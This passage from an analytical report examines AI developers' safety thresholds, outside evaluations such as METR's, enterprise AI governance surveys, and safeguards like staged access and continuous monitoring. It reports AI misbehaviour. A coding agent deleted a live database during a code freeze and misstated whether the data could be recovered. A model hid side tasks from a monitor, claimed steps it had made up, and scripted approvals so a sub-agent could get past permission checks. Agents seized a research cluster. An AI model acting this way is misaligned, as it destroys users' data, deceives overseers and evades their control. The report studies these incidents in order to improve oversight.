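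None of this proves that Anthropic changed a threshold to keep a model below it. The company could have removed much of the doubt by rating the same model under both wordings and publishing both results. Readers could then have treated the change as a clarification if the ratings matched, or judged whether the new rule was better if they differed.

### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the thresholds described here, chose the tests, decided when a model had crossed one, and judged whether their protections were good enough. Each company has a great deal to lose from judging strictly.

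The best argument for leaving these decisions to the developers is that they know the most. Only OpenAI's staff could have seen Astra's results within days, and METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to form a view of its own. The companies' most recent decisions also went against their short-term interests. OpenAI gave its most important new model its most alarming rating just before launch, and Anthropic announced that it had met a safety threshold nine days before its shares began trading.

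However, rules on share sales may partly explain Anthropic's timing, since a company that misleads investors before a sale can face lawsuits and penalties. The prospectus discussed acceleration more frankly than the public Risk Report had, and Anthropic revised those statements twice in about two weeks, although its safety policy allowed it to wait for a later report.

Outside evaluators help, but they usually rely on information from the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, and on what it knew of earlier models. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Such an evaluator can catch weak reasoning, as METR did in February, but would find it much harder to notice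 a result the developer had left out.

A developer can also misjudge its own models without being dishonest. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had been getting around restrictions on real websites. Those incidents were minor and may not have called for a pause, but Anthropic had been more confident than its knowledge of its models justified.

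Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, and he supports a call to subpoena the company. This would let someone other than the developer and its invited reviewers examine the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors. Legislators would still need the time and expertise to judge whether 1.97 is close enough to 2.

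## Has AI adoption in companies outrun their own governance?

Like AI developers, the companies that buy AI mostly judge their own readiness, and many tell survey researchers that they aren't ready. Official UK figures suggest that businesses aren't ready for AI in general, since most of those that use it have no written rules or security practices for it. The evidence about agents is weaker, because the best-known comparison is between companies' current governance and the use they expect in two years.

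### What the surveys found

The usual evidence comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026) and the survey behind McKinsey's maturity levels.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Adoption | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, from directors upwards, August–September 2025 | 23% of companies use agents at least moderately, and 74% expect to within two years | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |
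| McKinsey | People with AI governance, risk or investment roles at about 500 organisations, December 2025–January 2026 | Nearly two-thirds name security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents | Average maturity is 2.3 on a four-level scale, and about a third reach level 3 in governing agents |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 senior technology executives, January–April 2026 | Organisations expect to have 1,661 agents each by 2027, on average | 77% say adoption is outpacing governance, and 11% feel completely prepared for the next year's agents |

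The 74% is a forecast of agent use in two years' time. Deloitte asked, "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?", and had people answer for today and for two years from now. It compares the 74% with today's 21% for guardrails and concludes that agents are spreading faster than the guardrails, but the figure for agent use today is 23%, almost equal to the 21%.

The companies with mature governance may not be the ones using agents, though. If all of them were using agents at least moderately, about 2% of companies were doing so without mature governance. If none of them were, the share was 23%. Deloitte doesn't publish the overlap, so its survey can't show how large the gap was at the time.

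What "mature" means is also unclear, because Deloitte prints the question about use but not the one that produced the 21% figure. In a separate article, Deloitte gives examples of what the other companies lack: clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and a record of everything the agent does. Unless respondents saw a list like that, some may have counted a policy and a committee as mature governance. The research firm Gartner used different wording and also got low numbers. According to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, 24% of organisations with a central strategy for generative AI thought they had the right structures for governing agents, compared with only 4% of those without one.

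IBM's 77% has the same weakness. Adoption could "outpace" governance because the paperwork is a few weeks behind, or because nobody is monitoring a thousand agents. Two other results from IBM's survey are more useful because they describe what teams do: 70% of executives said teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track, and more than two-thirds said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. But the respondents run IT departments, and a sales director might describe the same events as getting around a slow approval process.

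Some of IBM's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It expects the average number of agents to rise by 38% by 2027, but puts growth across regions at 60% to 87%. Both can be right only if IBM calculated them differently, and it doesn't explain how.

All three sponsors sell advice or software that companies might buy to close a governance gap, so they have a reason to make the gap look large. Respondents have a reason to make it look small, since most would rather not describe their own organisation as careless. We can't easily tell which bias is stronger, but the answers still have some value.

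### Which companies do the surveys describe?

Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use. The organisations in IBM's survey averaged about 33,500 employees and $14.4 billion in annual revenue. Most businesses do not resemble these organisations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

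Large firms use AI more than small ones, so a simple count of firms understates how many people work at a company that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The sponsored surveys therefore describe a minority of companies, though these companies employ many people.

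Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who answers the survey. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of UK businesses with at least ten employees were using AI in June 2026, while a survey of senior executives put the figure at 71% of UK firms. ONS says this is partly because executives report whether the firm uses any AI anywhere, while lower estimates come from asking about particular workers or business functions.

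### Do plans turn into deployments?

The 74% may be too high, because companies often announce plans they don't carry out. Over short periods, though, their forecasts about AI have recently been good. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that.

According to TechInformed, a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper found that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. By the end of 2025 the forecast was close. Just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

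Those forecasts covered any use of AI, six months ahead. Deloitte's respondents predicted how much they would use agents in two years, and expected the share with at least moderate use to more than triple. There is some precedent for this, since AI use among UK businesses nearly tripled between September 2023 and June 2026. But that took almost three years, and even then only 10% of the businesses using AI told ONS that they used it extensively.

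Agents may be spreading more slowly. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in May and June 2026 reported scaling agents in IT, the highest figure for any business function. "Scaling" is probably a stricter test than "moderate" use in Deloitte's survey, so the two surveys can't be compared directly, but McKinsey's result suggests that large-scale use of agents was still unusual about nine months after Deloitte's survey.

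### What independent data adds

UK official surveys are better evidence, because the government isn't selling governance software and the researchers sampled ordinary businesses. But the surveys cover AI in general and include little about agents.

For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those using AI, 17% had any policy or guidelines on it: 5% had a formal written policy and 12% an informal one. (The survey's own summary gets this the wrong way round and gives 17% as the share with no policy.)

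The 17% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because many UK businesses are sole traders, who have little need for a written policy. Among large businesses that used AI, 56% had a formal policy. Still, 82% of large businesses that handle digital data used AI, so about 36% of all large businesses handling such data used it without a formal written policy. Some of those will have had informal guidance.

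A policy may also leave out what an agent can access, which is the most important question for an agent. Only 62% of businesses with a policy or guidelines said these covered AI's access to their data and files. Those businesses make up about one in ten of all businesses using AI.

DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted AI tools and another 10% were adopting or considering them. Among these two groups combined, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

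The 24% is a share of a group that includes companies only considering AI, which may not need security practices yet. The companies with such practices made up about 7.4% of all businesses. Even if all of them were already using AI, no more than about 35% of the businesses that had adopted it could have had security practices for it.

The rest may still have had some protection, because ordinary security controls also limit what an AI tool can do, and 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights. But these results are good evidence that many businesses started using AI before they had thought about its particular risks. They are about a year old, so some businesses that planned to add protections may have done so since.

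There is less independent evidence about what companies do after they write a policy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative found that 87% of companies had not publicly committed to a named AI governance framework, and that 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight, according to Fierce Network. But a company can monitor its agents closely without disclosing it, or publish a policy and ignore it, so an audit of the controls in use would give better evidence of actual practice than another survey.

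### Is governance catching up?

Governance is improving. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Deloitte found that 30% of companies considered themselves highly prepared on risk and governance, up six percentage points from the year before. At that rate, 42% would consider themselves highly prepared by autumn 2027, when 74% expect to be using agents at least moderately. Two years of data are a poor basis for a forecast, but they give little reason to think the gap will close on its own.

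The largest improvement is in Box's *Control* (2026). Box, which sells software for managing company documents, found that the share of organisations with "established or advanced" AI governance rose from 24% to 73% in a year. However, only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data. At least 39% of organisations therefore claimed established or advanced governance without having such standards, which is more than half of those that claimed it.

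Writing a framework is quicker than changing permissions on hundreds of systems, so the gap isn't surprising. A high governance score may therefore be weak evidence that a company has limited what its agents can access.

AI adoption hasn't completely outrun governance at companies whose own rules are slowing it down. In Box's survey, 76% of respondents said their governance requirements were delaying agents. McKinsey's respondents named security and risk as the main barrier to scaling agents, ahead of regulation and technical limits. But the rules may be delaying only official projects while employees use whatever AI tools they like.

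Incident counts ought to show whether all this matters, but they vary too much to be useful:

- McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same as the year before.
- Box found that 49% had had an AI tool show someone content they shouldn't have been able to see.
- IBM found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in a year, of which 17% took more than four hours to contain.

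These surveys must be counting different things. A few companies with thousands of minor incidents could also raise IBM's average a lot. McKinsey treats it as a bad sign that almost 60% of the organisations with incidents had a "satisfactory or negative" view of their response. But only about 40 organisations (8% of 500) had incidents, and "satisfactory" isn't obviously bad.

Better-governed companies may report more incidents. In Box's survey, 60% of the most advanced organisations reported a data exposure, compared with 46% of the least advanced. Advanced companies run more agents, so more can go wrong, but they also look harder for incidents. Among the least advanced, 28% either knew of no incident or had never checked, so a low count could reflect either safety or a lack of checking.

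### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

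This account relies largely on Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database and that this "should never be possible".

A capability test wouldn't have caught the problem, because deleting a database takes permission rather than skill. Testing whether the agent obeyed a freeze would have been more useful, but even a model that obeys 99 times out of 100 can do a lot of damage the one time it doesn't.

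A stage review might have helped if the agent had needed approval to move from practice data to live data. But it could already reach the live database while Lemkin still thought of the work as a trial, so it never needed that approval.

The freeze was an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. An access rule barring the agent from changing live data would have prevented the deletion. Replit itself chose this remedy and began automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", Masad said in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

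### OpenClaw at work

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on a person's computer and connect to their other services. In January 2026 Jason Grad, an executive at a tech start-up, warned his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts, calling it "unvetted and high-risk for our environment". A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes both accounts from a *Wired* report.

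The fears about OpenClaw were reasonable. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists several security flaws, including one that let people bypass the tool's login check. But the warnings and bans show only that managers expected employees to install OpenClaw at work, not how many did or whether any company lost data because of it.

Testing the underlying language model would have helped little here either, because the new risk came from what the model could reach once OpenClaw gave it access to a computer. The model may already have passed its developer's tests.

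A stage review would probably have caught the risk, since Grad objected because nobody had vetted the tool. But companies usually start a review when a team asks for money, signs a contract or proposes a project, and an employee who downloads free software does none of these.

The access rules in CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* banned OpenClaw from the company's devices and told staff not to connect personal devices running it to company systems. The second rule matters because an agent on a personal laptop can do just as much harm once it has the employee's work login. Written bans like these depend on employees reading and following them, unless the company also blocks unapproved software and unknown devices.

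### Use that never reaches a review

Most unapproved use is probably more routine than OpenClaw, which attracted attention because it could do so much. An employee might, for example, paste a contract into a free chatbot to get a summary. ONS found that 55% of employees in Great Britain reported using AI for work or education in May and June 2026, while only 35% of UK businesses reported using it. ONS suggests some employees may be using AI tools independently.

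The comparison is imperfect because large businesses employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Of those with 250 or more employees, 49% reported using it. The businesses that use AI may therefore employ well over 35% of workers. Unapproved use could explain some of the remaining gap, but so could use by self-employed people, use for studying, or managers not knowing what their company has bought. Large businesses were especially likely to tell ONS that they weren't sure how much AI they used.

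Most businesses using AI have no policy on it, so employees who use it without approval aren't breaking any rule. A strict approval process could increase unapproved use if it takes months, because people who need to finish something today will use their own accounts.

Suppliers can also add AI to software that a company has already approved. Suppose a law firm reviewed its document system in 2022, and in 2026 the supplier adds an assistant that can search every file. The firm hasn't bought anything or started a project, so nothing prompts a review. This is harder to catch than the replaced model in the insurer example, because the insurer had at least approved an AI system.

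The UK government's business survey suggests that many large companies could be getting AI this way. Among large businesses using AI, 57% had AI tools built into existing systems, such as office software or customer databases. Some will have chosen and reviewed those tools carefully, but the survey doesn't separate them from companies that simply received the tools in an update.

An access rule helps only partly. If the law firm's system already stops junior staff from opening confidential files, and the assistant respects those permissions, it can't show junior staff what the files contain. But many companies have let old permissions grow too broad. This did little harm while people had to know where to look, whereas an assistant that searches everything can show employees confidential files that they were never meant to see.

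Companies could ask suppliers about such changes, but most don't formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers. DSIT and the Home Office found that 15% of businesses did so, rising to 48% of large ones. One AI leader told Deloitte that their organisation had no clear inventory of even its own active AI tools and models, because teams had built them without any central record.

Even when a company reviews a new system, the review may not stop it from adopting that system. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business in the UK security survey adopted a new customer database even though the interviewee had warned colleagues that it didn't support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords.

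## Which designs could keep protections ahead of use?

A review protects people only if it comes early enough and somebody acts on the result. Developers and outside researchers have tried or proposed several designs that would make both more likely.

| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched on before the tests are conclusive | Late recognition | Anthropic, OpenAI |
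| Review before internal use | Late recognition inside the company | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Access widened in steps | Late recognition, by limiting who is exposed | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Continuous monitoring | Late recognition, and changes that no trigger covers | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Outside assessment of a whole company | Late recognition and incomplete coverage | METR, with four developers |
| Triggers that combine capability and use | Changes that no trigger covers | Anthropic, in part |

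### Acting before the tests are conclusive

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below its weapons threshold to need only the ordinary ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to launch its next most advanced model under ASL-3, even if nobody had shown that that model needed it. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected them to need several rounds of improvement.

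The next model, Claude Opus 4, came out three months later. It clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and didn't come near the threshold, so Anthropic left it under ASL-2.

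The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic staff described three kinds of request: forbidden, acceptable but related to weapons, and clearly harmless. They used a language model to write examples of each, then trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Making a weapon takes many steps and repeated questions, so Anthropic didn't try to block every fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

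Other measures supported the classifiers. Slower monitoring could judge conversations more accurately, though too late to interrupt them. Anthropic paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new one. Anthropic also reported using more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives staff a better chance of noticing.

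In the earlier timing example, building safeguards in advance cut the worst-case exposure from 66 days to 11. Anthropic did better for its public customers by running the protections from launch day while the assessment continued. But acting early doesn't guarantee coverage. The May 2025 report describes the classifiers as consistent across third-party environments, yet they were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms from May 2025 until April 2026.

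Anthropic expected the classifiers to need only "moderate" extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. A company that adds protections because it suspects a model is dangerous also has less reason to find out whether it is. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2. In its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and that it may examine such questions in less detail when the necessary protections are already in place.

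That seems reasonable for known weapons, since a firm answer wouldn't change what Anthropic does. It would be bad practice where the next level of protection hasn't been built yet, because the developer couldn't switch it on.

OpenAI took a similar approach to the risk of hacking. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains that the company had begun planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In December, the company warned that upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

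The early planning gave staff time to prepare for GPT-5.3-Codex, released eight weeks later, but it didn't prevent the dispute over that model's safeguards. OpenAI used the same reasoning with Astra in August 2026.

A developer that assumed the worst about every model would have to put expensive safeguards on harmless ones too. Anthropic avoided this by applying the precaution to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. This approach works only if the tests can at least separate clearly safe models from those that might not be.

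### Reviewing a model before employees use it

Anthropic used to let employees work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Some used it in coding tools that could act without asking for approval at each step. Early signs of a large jump in ability made the company more cautious with Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of these tools and let only a small group test it.

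Before Anthropic released the model to its employees on 24 February 2026, staff ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. They replayed a week of employees' real coding requests and checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on capability tests. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys. Research leaders then reviewed the combined findings.

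The review found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and the model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Anthropic judged these problems acceptable for internal use.

The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one, the model wasn't allowed to start another agent with permission checks turned off. It instead started one with ordinary permissions, then wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission.

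Some of these behaviours were so rare that a one-day test would probably miss them. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 responses would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, and staff would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The test would also need to imitate the long working sessions in which the most serious incidents happened, which Anthropic found its automated tests struggled to do.

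The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the 24-hour review an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, and its August 2026 Risk Report describes a review process before internal deployment. As Mowshowitz summarises it, this process is much shorter than a full review and consists mostly of discussion among the main people involved. Most or all of the evidence comes from versions saved earlier in training. For "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic also began with limited use in places with better controls.

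Such a review could catch an obvious problem already present in the earlier versions, or a plan to give a powerful model access to poorly protected systems. It could also catch a missing safeguard if somebody asks where the monitors are running. It would probably miss a dangerous ability that appeared late in training and anything that shows up only after thousands of hours of real work.

Mowshowitz objects that internal use may pose the greatest danger, so the main review should come before it. Anthropic could reply that it can't get some of the evidence any other way, since monitored use by employees revealed what the 24-hour test had missed. Both points are good, and Anthropic's treatment of Model 2 offers a compromise in which a small group uses the model under close monitoring and the company does its main review before everyone else gets access. Researchers would lose days or weeks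 with their best tool, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but a much smaller one than withholding the model altogether.

In late 2025, companies differed on whether outsiders finished their safety tests before broad internal use. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one developer said they had, while another said they had finished afterwards.

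IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's current policy instead gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses much greater risks. IAPS's trigger is easier to apply on time because employees start using a model on a known date, though someone still has to judge whether the model is "substantially" more capable.

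### Widening access in steps

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, through its Project Glasswing programme, for defensive security work. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the release. Its thresholds don't cover hacking, and the company thought the catastrophic risks they do cover would have stayed low without the restriction. The restricted release shows that a developer may act well when its rules have a gap, but a less careful company could have sold the same model to everyone without breaking an identical policy.

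A restricted release limits how many people can use a dangerous ability while the developer is still learning about it, though it doesn't help the developer recognise that ability sooner. Before each expansion, staff can also check what the previous group did with the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the company's current delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Making release depend on whether the protections are ready is better than setting a fixed waiting period.

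OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives selected defenders Astra's advanced security abilities, widening access to an ability instead of a whole model. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include a similar arrangement for biology. Organisations can get exemptions from certain classifiers if Anthropic has verified that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. Anthropic keeps monitoring them and can turn the classifiers back on.

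Restricting an ability usually blocks less useful work than withholding a model, because most customers never need to break into a browser. But it relies on software that can distinguish defenders from attackers, who often ask the same questions. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt work that doesn't appear related to security. Withholding the whole model avoids that problem but prevents a lot of useful work. By June 2026 Anthropic had also moved away from a single restricted product. It released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the model was so powerful.

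The people who get access first may not be the ones who need it most. A large software company is a more obvious partner than a hospital with old computers and two technicians. If attackers get a comparable model from another developer, the hospital has lost time without gaining protection. This objection is strongest when the first group keeps the benefits to itself, and weaker when the partners maintain widely used software, because the hospital then receives the repairs too. A developer could show which is happening by publishing how many flaws its partners have fixed.

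Access limits can also fail, as they did when a few contractors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. An incident-free trial with a few partners is weak evidence of what will happen at scale. Anthropic's outside partners reported no serious alignment incidents in their small trial, but behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses might not have appeared at all.

The stage rules described earlier have no checkpoint for growth in use after general release, and expanding access in steps could add one. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached a product with 500 million weekly users within days. If OpenAI had paused for a week at 1% of them, it could still have learned from five million people's experience, but only if it had been checking for flattery.

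### Monitoring use continuously

Continuous monitoring can detect misuse or misbehaviour between scheduled tests, while people are using the model. It can do this even if the developer didn't predict the cause, which might be a new ability, a new permission or a new kind of customer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning.

However, monitoring can't replace capability tests. If a model could help design a virus but nobody has asked it to, monitoring won't reveal that ability. The developer would still need to know about it to decide how well to protect the model's weights from theft.

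OpenAI's estimate of a roughly 20% overhead applies to the computing used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than training it. With a fixed number of chips, a company with this overhead can do about 17% less of the monitored work, because work that took 100 units of computing now takes 120. If monitored inference used 30% of the company's computing before the change, the overhead would equal 6% of its original total. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between types of work, so other companies' figures may differ.

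Monitoring also interrupts users' work. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For businesses that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. An agent that has been working overnight could therefore lose hours to a false alarm.

The cost of monitoring gives companies a reason to monitor only what they think is dangerous. OpenAI did this before July 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an area it wasn't monitoring. Anthropic checks only samples of some of its internal traffic, which is cheaper but misses some individual events. A company could defend either choice, since checking every harmless summary as closely as every attack on a browser would waste money, but that defence is weaker for tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

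Unlike a test before release, monitoring grows with use. If a chatbot goes from one million users to thirty million, the developer has to pay for thirty times as much checking to keep the same coverage. That is expensive, but the protection keeps up without anyone having to notice that a threshold has been crossed.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

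METR designed the assessment to recur on a schedule, whether or not a company is about to release anything, so a model that never goes on sale still gets some outside attention. Asking a company how it monitors AI across the business may also reveal gaps that a test of one model would not. METR tentatively plans a second round for late 2026.

The first round focused on "rogue deployments", groups of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but couldn't have made them very hard to find and shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. Four months after the assessment window closed, agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. METR had identified this kind of danger, but its assessment didn't require any company to act,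 and the second round was still months away.

The companies took part voluntarily, and METR had to make concessions. Any company could have left without the public finding out, if it left before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of these decisions.

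An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. The companies could not block the joint report, an improvement on some other arrangements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

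A legal right of access would deal with the objection better than improved voluntary terms would. Anthropic recommends something similar in its own policy. It thinks the best arrangement would probably be to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Regular assessments seem to need only a modest staff. METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, assessing four companies twice a year would take 220 weeks of work a year, or about five full-time people. Covering every major risk would take several times as many people, and few have the skills. Even so, their salaries would be tiny compared with the companies' spending on computing. Access to confidential information is probably harder to obtain than staff.

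### Joining capability to use

Anthropic's misalignment threshold already depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. Anthropic decided that the threshold applied to Mythos Preview and several earlier models. It published a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview, in which it rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models.

This shows that a usage threshold can lead to real work before a model looks seriously dangerous. The threshold is easiest to apply inside the developer's company, where staff can find out what the model can access. Elsewhere, the customer knows what its agent can access but usually not how capable the model is, while the developer often knows how capable the model is but not what the agent can access.

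A combined rule would need information from both of them. IMDA's guidance lists model updates among the reasons for a customer to review an agent, but it doesn't tie the review to a capability rating. The table shows a hypothetical rule that would make that connection. Under this rule, the developer rates each model, the supplier passes the rating on before switching models, and the customer's duties depend on what its system can reach.

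| What the customer's system can reach | If the developer's rating rises | If the customer gives the system more access |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | Record the change | Move to the matching row and review before granting access |
| Confidential records, which it can read but not change | Keep the old model until someone has rechecked the access limits | Review before granting access |
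| Payments, live records or running code | Keep the old model until someone has tested the limits against the new one | Review and test before granting access |

The insurer from the earlier example has an assistant that can read customer records, so the second row applies. When its supplier wants to switch to a model that can find unknown software flaws, the insurer keeps the old version while someone checks whether the limits on the assistant's access rely on the assistant being bad at hacking. The last column covers a customer who gives an existing agent permission to make payments, a change that no developer's capability test would detect.

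Tying reviews to ratings would also keep the work manageable. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and each gets a new model every two months. Reviewing every update would mean 240 reviews a year. If each system's model rises in rating once a year, those increases would trigger 40 reviews, and the company could concentrate on the systems with the most access.

Under this design, the customer would inherit the developer's mistakes. If the developer takes four months to recognise a dangerous ability, the customer's review comes four months late. A model could also improve a great deal without moving up a level. Limits on access help because they apply whatever the rating. Customers could also treat an overdue assessment as a reason for review.

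The ratings would also have to be comparable across suppliers. OpenAI rates hacking ability as High or Critical, while none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers it. A customer that uses both companies' models would need a common scale, perhaps from an outside body such as AISI. The customer would also need suppliers to keep the old model running during the review. A large bank might be able to negotiate that, but a small insurer probably couldn't unless a regulator or an industry-standard contract required it.
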